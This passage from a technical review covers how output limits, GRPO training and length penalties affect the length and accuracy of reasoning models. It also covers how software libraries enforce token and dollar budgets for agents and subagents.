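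| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 58.6% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,472 | 88.0% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 42.8% | 7.6% |
| Hunyuan3 | 9,552 | 81.5% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 46.3% | 22.4% |
| Step-Flash | 10,147 | 80.2% | 71.7% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 25.8% |
| GLM-Air | 11,278 | 86.1% | 71.7% | 49.6% | 28.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 15,207 | 80.0% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 21.0% | 0.1% |

Halving the limit from 32K to 16K cost Gemini-3-Flash one point and Qwen-3.6-Plus 24. The reason is simple arithmetic. If F is the share of responses that a model finishes within the limit, its accuracy is

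F × (accuracy of finished responses) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of cut-off responses)

The last factor is close to zero, because a response cut off mid-reasoning usually contains no answer. The loss therefore depends mainly on F, and a model that reasons briefly by habit finishes more of its responses. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) supports this account. In its main test, raising a Qwen model's output limit from 20K to 100K tokens greatly reduced invalid answers but left accuracy among the valid ones about the same.

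F also depends on the problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) applied a limit of 32,768 tokens to eight models. The limit cut off fewer than 1% of responses on MATH-500, but 7% to 11% of the reasoning models' responses on AIME.

Average response length is a poor guide to accuracy when the limit is very tight. Gemini-3-Flash has the shortest responses and the highest accuracy at limits down to 4K tokens, but at 1K Step-Flash and Hunyuan3 do much better. These two adjust their length more to the problem. At the 32K limit, Step-Flash used 5.6 times as many tokens on AIME as on MATH-500, while Gemini-3-Flash used only 2.9 times as many. Step-Flash evidently solves many easy problems in a few hundred tokens, since at the 1K limit it averaged 794 tokens on MATH-500 and got 48.6% right. An operator planning a tight cap should therefore look at how many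 responses finish below it rather than at the mean length.

How models trained to different lengths rank also depends on the limit at which they are tested. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a model trained under a 4K budget scored 35.9% at a 4K limit, while one trained under an 8K budget scored 24.3%. At an 8K limit, the 4K-trained model scored 44.3% and the 8K-trained model scored 50.2%.

A cap can also cut off an answer that the model has already found. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an AIME problem whose answer is 117. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right approach within a few hundred tokens, then repeatedly checked its work until it reached the 8,192-token limit. The response ended at "answer is 11", and the scoring program marked it wrong.

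### Is half an argument worse than none?

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) argue that incomplete reasoning can be worse than none. They measured how many tokens four models normally used on mathematics problems, then allowed them between 10% and 70% of that. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of the problems right, compared with 53% when it answered without reasoning. Grok 4.1, by contrast, still got 83% right with a tenth of its usual tokens.

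Su and colleagues conclude that unfinished reasoning actively misleads models, but their design cannot establish this because responses that end before the answer also count as wrong. The errors may come from misleading partial reasoning, or from responses that were cut off before the model could answer.

Experiments suggest that cutting reasoning short is usually harmless if the model still gets to answer. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut completed reasoning at points where the model had been especially unsure of its next word. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing 67.4% of the tokens lowered it by 8.6 points. A fixed limit would do more harm, because it cuts the most from problems that need the most reasoning, while these cuts left more tokens for those problems.

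Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, chose a task in which it is easy to see what the model had not yet done. They gave six open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the value of an item and a menu of five or seven possible bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. The models had to pick the bid with the highest expected profit:

chance of winning × (value − bid)

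A calculator solves this exactly, while the models worked through the bids one after another. Khaleti and colleagues made each model reason for a fixed number of tokens, asked for its choice, and measured how much of the calculator's advantage over a model with no reasoning it had recovered. If q is the profit from the chosen bid as a share of the best profit on the menu, the score after c tokens is

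(q(c) − q(0)) / (q(calculator) − q(0))

A score of 100% means the model did as well as the calculator. On win rates from eBay auctions, 256 tokens of reasoning helped very little. Scores ranged from −9% to 15%, and only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did worse than with no reasoning. At 768 tokens, scores ranged from 42% to 85%. Five of the models also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens and could stop when they were done. They scored between 91% and 100%.

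The jump occurs because comparing all the bids takes a certain number of tokens. The models needed a median of 544 to 840 tokens to compare seven bids. For the three Qwen models, 73% to 79% of the shortfall at 768 tokens came from cases in which they had not yet reached the best bid, or had ranked it first but not finished the list. In one case, Qwen3-4B had correctly ranked bid A first and was working on bid E when its reasoning was cut off. It then chose bid C, the highest on the menu. Without the cut-off, it finished E and chose A.

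In one case, adding an instruction made the cap more damaging. Khaleti and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to end by listing the expected profit of every option, and its score at 768 tokens fell from 66% to 44%. Its lists had become too long to fit within the cap, and 61 of its 107 new errors were lists that were cut off.

The wording of the cut-off also affects scores. Khaleti and colleagues first asked for the answer without inserting the end-of-reasoning marker, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning often named the best bid in its reasoning but gave a different one as its answer. When they inserted the marker before asking, Phi-4-mini-reasoning's score rose from 42% to 84%. Four of the other models gained 5 to 14 points, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing. Software that cuts off a model's reasoning should therefore insert the end-of-reasoning marker before asking for an answer, as a forced transition does.

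In this task, a tight cap also lost more money than it saved. If winners pay what they bid, the Qwen models' wrong choices at 768 tokens cost the bidder an average of $30 to $36 per decision, while letting the same models finish reasoning cost about one cent.

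## How rewarding only the final answer affects the length of reasoning

Reasoning models differ greatly in how long they reason when no limit is set, and training accounts for much of the difference. Developers train these models largely by outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the final result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Training makes successful responses more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. The program does not check the reasoning or its length.

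In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek describes one such training run, which produced R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without worked examples. During 10,400 updates to the model, its accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek takes the growth in length as a sign that the model learned to use extra thinking time to check its work and try other approaches. Other researchers argue that much of the growth is a side effect of the training algorithm.

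### A reward that puts no price on tokens

Suppose a developer charged the model for every token. The reward for a response would be

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

where λ is the price of one token. Thinking for longer then raises the expected reward only if

gain in the probability of success > λ × added tokens

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and 5,000 extra tokens raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points, those tokens raise the expected reward by 0.02. Without a length penalty (λ = 0), training therefore favours the longer response. A penalty of λ = 0.00001 per token subtracts 0.05, so the expected reward falls by 0.03 overall and training favours the shorter response. The two responses have the same expected reward when λ = 0.000004.

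Outcome-based training puts no penalty on tokens (λ = 0), so any gain in accuracy raises the reward, however many tokens it takes. This explains why a model would learn to reason at length where that helps, but not why its responses would grow where extra reasoning adds nothing, since tokens that don't change the outcome earn no reward.

When training rewards only the final answer, the only limit on length is the maximum response length. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and at 65,536 after that. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer receives no accuracy reward. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the cap, which suggests that the lower cap had been cutting off reasoning that would have led to correct answers.

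### How GRPO spreads the reward over tokens

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which is now common. In its standard form it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program gives each response a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
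4. It makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because it averages over the tokens of each response, the push on a single token is the advantage divided by the length of the response.

In a group of four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58.

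| Response | Advantage | Push on each token if the response has 1,000 tokens | If it has 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.00173 | +0.000173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00058 | −0.000058 |

When training divides the penalty for a wrong response equally among its tokens, each token of a 10,000-token response receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 1,000-token one. This discourages short wrong responses more strongly than long ones, so wrong responses tend to get longer. Dividing the reward for a correct response the same way gives each token of a shorter response more encouragement, so correct responses tend to get shorter.

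Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this length bias and proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for responses of every length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

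The bias also appears in software for PPO, an older algorithm. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found that all five did. Some researchers had reproduced DeepSeek's growth in length with PPO, but their software had the same flaw.

Correcting GRPO's length bias does not seem to reduce accuracy. In *λ-GRPO*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models with standard GRPO and with a version that weights every token in the group equally. For each model, the two versions' average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points.

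### Learned skill or by-product?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses grew longer as rewards rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong responses, with no overall loss of accuracy. Some of the growth under GRPO was therefore a by-product of the loss function, the formula that training minimises.

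Measurements in *R²PO* (2026) fit half of this account. After 100 updates with GRPO, the average length of wrong responses to grade-school problems rose from 281 to 295 tokens. Correct responses stayed at 212, although the bias should have shortened them. These averages are rough because the test used only 100 problems.

Wrong responses might also lengthen because the model improves. As it starts to solve the easier problems, the ones it still gets wrong are harder and take more reasoning. The average wrong response would then be longer even if the length of the model's reasoning on each problem stayed the same.

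In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) partly test this. They used a simplified method with equal weights to train models on only their correct responses, only their incorrect ones, or both, and compared the results with GRPO. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

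| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Countdown accuracy | Length of wrong Countdown responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 75.0% | 53.6% | Roughly constant |
| Correct and incorrect | 76.4% | 65.9% | Fell, then rose substantially |
| GRPO | 78.2% | 71.4% | Fell, then rose substantially |
| Incorrect responses only | 76.0% | 0.0% | Not given |

The model trained only on correct responses went from solving almost no Countdown puzzles to solving more than half, but its wrong responses did not get longer. A change in which problems remain unsolved is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and training on wrong responses evidently matters too.

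Samineni and colleagues conclude that the growth is an artefact and report no evidence that longer responses improve reasoning. But on Countdown, where they measured length, the model whose responses stayed short scored 18 points below the one trained with GRPO, so some of the extra reasoning may have been useful. Results for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B suggest otherwise, since it scored 44.0% on Countdown when trained on correct responses alone and 37.7% with GRPO.

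Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran a similar experiment and repeated it with the length bias removed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only correct or only incorrect responses, then tested it with response limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. The drop in accuracy at the lower limit roughly indicates how often a model reasons at length.

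| Trained on | Benchmark | Points lost at the lower limit, standard GRPO | Points lost, length bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect responses | AIME 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Correct responses | AIME 2024 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Incorrect responses | AMC 2023 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Correct responses | AMC 2023 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Removing the bias narrowed the gap between the two kinds of training, but most of it remained. Penalising wrong responses therefore seems to encourage long reasoning for another reason too. It may teach the model not to settle on an answer too early, which would be useful. However, the differences are only a point or two, and the measure is indirect.

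Rewarding only correct answers does not always lengthen reasoning. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers trained a model that answers questions about images this way, and its responses became shorter early in training while its accuracy improved. When they rewarded the model for writing more, its responses grew much longer but its accuracy hardly changed, so length alone does not make a model more accurate.

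The evidence suggests that responses grow longer partly because the model gains skill and partly as a by-product of training. The length bias shortens correct responses, so it cannot explain any growth in those, but the experiments with Dr. GRPO show that not all growth is useful. It is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because DeepSeek's length curve combines correct and incorrect responses, and the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not include the division by length.

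A model may also be able to recheck its work before this training. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote words like "wait" and went back over its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with such passages were not necessarily more accurate than those without them.

### Reasoning past the answer

Researchers call reasoning "overthinking" when it uses tokens without improving the answer. Work from 2026 has concentrated on an easily identified form, in which a model reaches the right answer and then keeps reasoning.

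*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traces overthinking to the way GRPO assigns credit. GRPO gives every token in a correct response the same positive advantage, including those written after the answer. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the right answer first appeared. Successful responses also repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones to the same question. Training would then reinforce the repetition along with the solution and so lengthen correct responses, whereas the length bias shortens them.

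Their remedy is to edit responses during training. Software finds the sentence where the right answer first appears and checks that the model can finish from about there. It then adds a copy of the response that stops there. The edited copy scores 1, a correct original 0 and a wrong response −1, so the model learns to stop sooner. The table gives reasoning tokens and accuracy, both averaged over three years of AIME, a graduate-level science test and a programming benchmark.

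| Model | Before further training | GRPO | GRPO with a length penalty | Edited responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 tokens, 71.8% | 16,739, 71.5% | 17,051, 70.5% | 12,545, 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 tokens, 63.6% | 13,365, 63.2% | 13,030, 62.6% | 10,572, 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 tokens, 80.8% | 13,238, 78.7% | 13,710, 79.1% | 10,979, 79.8% |

Editing removed 22% to 28% of the tokens. Accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell by one point for the largest, so about a quarter of these models' reasoning was nearly unnecessary, at least on these tests. On programming, editing removed only 8% to 17% of the tokens.

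The same figures give weaker support to the account of how overthinking arises. If GRPO steadily reinforced continuing to reason after reaching the answer, further training with it should have made responses longer, but it made them 2% to 9% shorter. These models had already been trained extensively, so the effect may be strongest earlier in training.

Continuing past an answer can also help, if the answer is wrong. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the cases where it helps from those where it doesn't in *Know When to Stop*. Their method, DASH, splits each response wherever the model states an answer. It rewards stretches that end in the right answer and penalises those that end in a wrong one. If a model reaches the right answer and then switches to a wrong one, DASH penalises only the later part, whereas GRPO would penalise the whole response.

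Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 57.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct responses | 56.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5% |

The gains from DASH are modest, and Dr. GRPO scored higher on AIME 2025 without it (50.3%) than with it (47.5%). But in its correct responses, the model noticed and resolved contradictions about twice as often with DASH as with GRPO (0.92 times per response against 0.47). By contrast, the bonus for short responses lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 61.8% to 58.5%, and the model corrected fewer of its mistakes, so pressure to be brief can remove useful checks along with useless ones.

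All of this evidence comes from questions, mostly in mathematics, that a model answers in a single response, so it is weak evidence about agents. An agent trained only on whether it completes the task also has no incentive to save tokens, since an extra search or test run doesn't lower its reward. But tools return new information, so a second check by an agent may be more useful than rechecking the same algebra. An agent's unnecessary steps would also cost more, because each one usually means sending the whole conversation again.

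### Penalising length

The obvious remedy is to put a price on tokens during training. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, tested a penalty that compares each correct response with the other correct responses to the same question. Wrong responses earn 0, and correct ones earn

1 − 0.2 × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation of lengths)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A correct response therefore always earns more than 0.8, however long it is.

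They applied the penalty to Qwen3-8B and measured average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks. The last column gives the average length as a share of the original model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 82.3% | 98% |
| GRPO with the penalty | 81.9% | 55% |
| The same, trained for longer | 68.5% | 10% |
| Penalty only on the questions answered most reliably | 83.4% | 53% |

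The penalty at first removed almost half the tokens without affecting accuracy, but accuracy began to decline after about 40 updates. On AIME 2024, it fell from 74.1% for the original model to 32.1%, as the average response shrank from 15,326 tokens to 2,037.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies even a penalty of at most 0.2. Suppose a group contains four correct responses of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their rewards are about 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, and their advantages are 1.32, 0.50, −0.50 and −1.32. The longest response is correct, yet its advantage is more than twice as negative as that of a wrong response in the earlier group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Cutting the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.02 would not change these advantages, because each reward's difference from the mean and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

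Without a length penalty, the model learns nothing from a group of responses that are all right or all wrong, because their rewards are equal. Mu and colleagues found that more than half the problems in two popular training sets produced such groups. With a penalty, the all-correct groups train the model only to be brief, which may be why Dai and colleagues saw length collapse quickly when the training problems were too easy.

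To solve this, they ranked the questions in each batch by how often the model got them right and applied the penalty only to the top 20%. On the rest, the model earned the usual 1 or 0. This version stayed stable for at least 100 updates and gave the best accuracy in the table. Mu and colleagues likewise penalised length only on problems that a model solved at least 75% of the time. This penalty and a response limit of 8,192 tokens together cut the average length by 26% with little loss of accuracy, but they stopped after 400 updates because further training hurt performance.

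The results of a length penalty depend heavily on the details. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with one, which reduced token use by only 4% and lowered accuracy by one point. A developer who adds a penalty has to keep measuring accuracy during training, especially on hard problems, where the collapse was worst.

### Training under a limit

Another approach keeps the reward for correctness but limits the length of responses during training. ThinkPrune (Hou et al., 2025) gives no credit to a response that has not finished within a set limit, and it lowers the limit in stages, so the model has to learn to reach its answer sooner.

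How much a fixed limit of this kind shortens a model's responses depends on how long they were originally. Mu and colleagues applied such limits to DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose responses on four benchmarks averaged 6,057 tokens. A limit of 8,192 tokens shortened them by 5.6% and one of 4,096 by 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than half a point in both cases.

The effect was much larger for a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses and often reasoned for longer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 39.3% on AIME 2024 before training under that limit and 51.7% afterwards. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, its score barely changed (55.3% before, 54.4% after), so training had mainly taught the model to do what it already could in fewer tokens.

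A training limit teaches the model a single budget, but operators need different budgets for different tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) therefore trained L1 with a target length in each prompt and reduced the reward as the response's length moved away from that target. After training, an operator can ask for a shorter or longer response by changing the number in the prompt.

In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that stating the token budget once is not enough, because the model may lose track of how much it has used. As reminders, their system inserts eight special tokens at equal intervals through the budget while the model is generating, and each one indicates how much remains. The model first learns what these tokens mean from example solutions. It then trains by reinforcement learning with budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens in turn, and finally with a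 mixture of all four.

The reward in this second stage is worth up to 1. A correct answer contributes 0.7, correct formatting 0.15, and length up to 0.15. For a budget of B tokens and a response of n tokens, the length score is

1 − ((B − n)/B)² within the budget, and 1 − 16 × ((n − B)/B)² beyond it, with a minimum of 0

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a response of 1,800 scores 0.99, one of 2,200 scores 0.84, and one of 2,500 scores 0. The formula also penalises unused budget, so a response of 1,000 tokens scores 0.75, less than one that exceeds the budget by 10%.

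Wen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

| Budget | Finished within budget after reinforcement learning with the 6,000-token budget only | After full training | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 47.0% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 67.8% | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 tokens | 76.2% | 95.0% | 85.8% |
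| 10,000 tokens | 85.6% | 97.2% | 87.4% |

Further training with tighter budgets clearly improved adherence. Before the final mixed stage, the model finished within the 2,000-token budget on 86.8% of the problems. The final stage lowered that rate somewhat but improved accuracy at 10,000 tokens.

On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, Wen and colleagues report that BudgetThinker's average accuracy was 4.2 points higher than the original model's and 5.7 points higher than ThinkPrune's. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the advantage nearly disappeared. With 2,000 tokens, BudgetThinker solved 16.3%, ThinkPrune 15.2% and the original model 14.8%. With 10,000, all three scored between 27.8% and 28.9%. Making a model more aware of its budget does not help much when the problem needs more reasoning than the budget allows. Wen and colleagues also say that methods such as L1 have difficulty keeping strictly to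 a limit, but they did not test L1.

### Why a trained habit is not a cap

Even after full training, BudgetThinker's model used more than 2,000 tokens on about 101 of the 500 problems, and more than 10,000 on 14. Training changes how likely a model is to stop in time but does not guarantee that it will, and the overrun rate measured on one set of problems may not hold for harder problems or other kinds of task.

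The reward also gives the model good reason to exceed its budget. In BudgetThinker's training, a correct, well-formatted answer that runs 25% over budget receives a reward of 0.85, while a wrong one that uses exactly the budget receives 0.30. The model therefore gets a higher reward for continuing if doing so turns a wrong answer into a right one. A developer could increase the penalty, but the collapse in Dai and colleagues' experiment shows the danger of penalizing length too heavily.

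Wen and colleagues also enforced the budget in their tests instead of relying on the training. When a response reached the budget, a forced transition ended the reasoning and left 50 tokens for the answer. The accuracy figures therefore describe a trained model under an enforced cap. The training limited how often the cap interrupted a response, to about one in five at 2,000 tokens.

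## Refusing a model call before it is sent

Training can make overruns rarer, but an operator who needs a firm limit has to enforce it in software. Most such software uses post-call accounting, which counts what each call used only after the response arrives, so it lets through the call that crosses the limit. Software that uses reservation instead sets aside the most a call could use before sending it, and refuses the call if the budget can't cover that amount.

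### Reserve, send, settle

Khan, who compiled the catalogue of budget overruns, also built a library called Token Budgets, which handles each model call in four steps:

1. It estimates the highest possible cost of the call, which is the input at the input price plus the maximum response length at the output price.
2. It compares this estimate with the balance. If the estimate is larger, it refuses the call, and the provider never receives it.
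3. Otherwise, it subtracts the estimate from the balance and sends the call.
4. When the response arrives, it reads the actual charge from the provider's usage report and returns the difference to the balance. If the call fails, the library keeps the whole reservation.

Suppose an agent with budget B has spent S so far, and its next call has an estimated maximum cost of r and an actual cost of c. The software sends the call only if S + r ≤ B. If c ≤ r, then S + c ≤ B, so the total stays within the budget after every call. The guarantee fails if the estimate is too low, if the provider bills for more output than the stated maximum, if prices change, or if earlier usage was underreported.

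For example, an agent might have a budget of 50 cents, with input priced at $3 per million tokens and output at $15. Each response is limited to 4,000 tokens but uses 1,000, and the input grows by 10,000 tokens per call.

| Call | Input tokens | Highest possible cost | Actual cost | Total after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 12.0¢ | 7.5¢ | 7.5¢ |
| 2 | 30,000 | 15.0¢ | 10.5¢ | 18.0¢ |
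| 3 | 40,000 | 18.0¢ | 13.5¢ | 31.5¢ |
| 4 | 50,000 | 21.0¢ | 16.5¢ | 48.0¢ |
| 5 | 60,000 | 24.0¢ | 19.5¢ | 67.5¢ |

With post-call accounting, the software sends call 5 because the total so far is 48 cents, which is under the 50-cent budget, and the run ends 35% over budget. With reservation, the software refuses call 4 because the 31.5 cents already spent plus the 21 cents reserved for the call would total 52.5 cents. The run stops with 18.5 cents left, although call 4 would have cost only 16.5 cents.

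The software can avoid some of this waste by lowering the call's output limit, though this raises the risk of truncation. The input of call 4 costs 15 cents, which leaves 3.5 cents for output, or about 2,300 tokens. That is more than the response needs, so the call can go ahead. If the highest possible cost of the next call exceeds the remaining budget, TokenOps, a cost-control system from Microsoft, either lowers the call's output limit or halts the run.

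### Tests against existing caps

Khan rebuilt a retry loop from the catalogue and ran it 30 times per system on Claude Sonnet 4, with a budget of two cents. The first three baselines were LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, with step limits of 20, 5 and 4 respectively. The fourth was LangGraph with a callback function that adds up the cost after each model call and stops the run past a threshold. The fifth was LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, with a dollar budget. All five baselines exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, and Token Budgets never did.

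These 30 runs provide far less evidence than 30 independent ones would. Khan set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the runs were nearly identical, and it is more cautious to count them as one observation per system. The library also never exceeded the limit in 160 runs at four temperatures, which are better evidence.

Three of the baselines also had only a step cap and no dollar limit. In a second test, Khan set a budget of $0.0054, ran most combinations ten times, and measured average spending as a share of the budget.

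| System | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, step cap | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, step cap | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, step cap | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph with cost callback | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Token Budgets | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The callback and LiteLLM overshot by 5% to 68%, the cost of one late call relative to such a small budget. A call of the same size would barely exceed a $5 budget. The step caps were unpredictable, and CrewAI's never took effect with Llama because malformed tool calls ended every run first. Token Budgets had 0% overshoot on Claude Haiku 4.5 only because the library refused the first call, so the agent did no work.

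The quality of the estimate matters more than the library. A four-line Python counter that used the same estimate also never exceeded the budget in 30 single-agent runs. With a cruder estimate, a Python imitation of the library used 168% of the budget on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% on Llama.

Khan tested Agent Contracts, the framework by Ye and Tan, separately from the five baselines and again found no overshoot, but the results are hard to interpret. In one comparison, with the budget of $0.0054, both systems refused the first call in all 30 runs. Khan gives the estimated cost of that call as $0.003271 and describes this as about six times the budget. It is about 60% of the budget, so one of the figures is probably off by a factor of ten. The enforcement component of Agent Contracts also failed in every run, and Khan had to enforce the cap with other code. In a later comparison, with a two-cent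 budget, Agent Contracts, Token Budgets and a Python counter each allowed one call and refused the second.

Khan concludes that Agent Contracts refuses calls in advance, but Ye and Tan describe a monitor that checks consumption after each action. In one of their experiments, the monitor halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000.

### Subagents that share a balance

Subagents that share a balance can overspend it if they all check it before any has recorded a cost. Khan compared a program with this fault to four alternatives, each with three subagents running in parallel. Amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent. Programs that made reservations reserved 31 for each call. Each call cost 23, except in the last row, where a shorter prompt cost 1.

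| Program | Budget | Subagents served | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared balance, lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared balance, lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 of 30 result demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often the race happens in practice. Three calls total 69, so the same faulty code stays within any budget of 69 or more, which makes the fault easy to miss in testing.

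With a lock, the subagents take turns reserving, but their model calls can still run in parallel. In the test, the first subagent reserved 31 of the 60, which left 29, and the program refused the other two. If it had made them wait, it could have served one of them, because the balance rose to 37 once the first call settled at 23.

However, a program will still run if the programmer forgets the lock, so Khan's library relies on ownership rules in the programming language Rust. A Rust value can have only one owner. Once one part of a program has handed the value to another, the compiler rejects any code in which the first part uses it again. Khan defined a budget as such a value. Spending from it uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one, and a program can split a budget in two but can't copy it. Khan wrote the faulty program in Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

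This protects against a careless programmer, but a correct lock keeps spending within the budget just as well. Few operators can use it, since none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust. The rules also apply only within one running program, and any code that can call the function for creating budgets can create a new budget.

Splitting a budget can leave every subagent unable to make a call. With a budget of 60, each subagent received 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve. A shared pool avoids this but may divide the money unevenly. When Khan added the library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, four subagents shared five cents and spent four. They drew on the pool first come, first served, and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

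Microsoft found a similar fault between separate programs. In a test of TokenOps, a research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent in another process, and the run had a budget of $2. Each process counted its own spending from zero, so together they could have spent $4 without failing a check. Microsoft moved the count to a shared ledger that both agents read and update.

TokenOps can read a shared ledger before every call, but this requires a network request each time. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the shared ledger just after each call. If two agents make calls at the same moment, both calls may be checked against an outdated balance and together exceed the limit. An operator who needs a strict limit has to choose the slower check against the shared ledger.

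### Budgets that an agent passes on

Agent Contracts has a rule for agents that delegate work: the budgets that an agent gives its subagents may not add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. If the parent has a budget of B and gives subagent i a budget of bᵢ, then

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

The rule applies separately to each resource, such as tokens or web searches, and at every level of delegation. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% as a reserve and dividing the rest among subagents either equally, by estimated difficulty, or by negotiation. Subagents that finish early return what they haven't used to the reserve. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and difficulty weights of 2, 1 and 1, the subagents get 45,000, 22,500 and 22,500 tokens. If the first one finishes after using 30,000, the reserve grows from 10,000 to 25,000.

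Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, using a chain of three agents that searched, analysed and reported, and found no violations. This is a weak test, because software that adds up budgets before assigning them can always refuse an excessive one. The rule limits only the budgets agents receive, so an agent can still consume more than its budget, as did the one that used 56,000 tokens with a limit of 40,000. If tokens are counted only after each call, every subagent can overshoot by one call. If reservation keeps each subagent within its budget, the total stays within the parent's.

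Their largest saving came from a test on 70 programming problems, in which one agent wrote code and another tested it. With a contract, the pair had at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and received regular updates on their usage. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. The pair used 90% fewer tokens on average with the contract (3,461 instead of 34,606) and solved 37 problems instead of 42. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on 70 problems could easily miss a real loss.

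The token cap probably explains little of this saving, because the average run with a contract used only 7% of the cap. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the mean, which suggests that a few very long runs accounted for much of the total. The round limit and the usage updates may have prevented such runs, but Ye and Tan made all the changes at once, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

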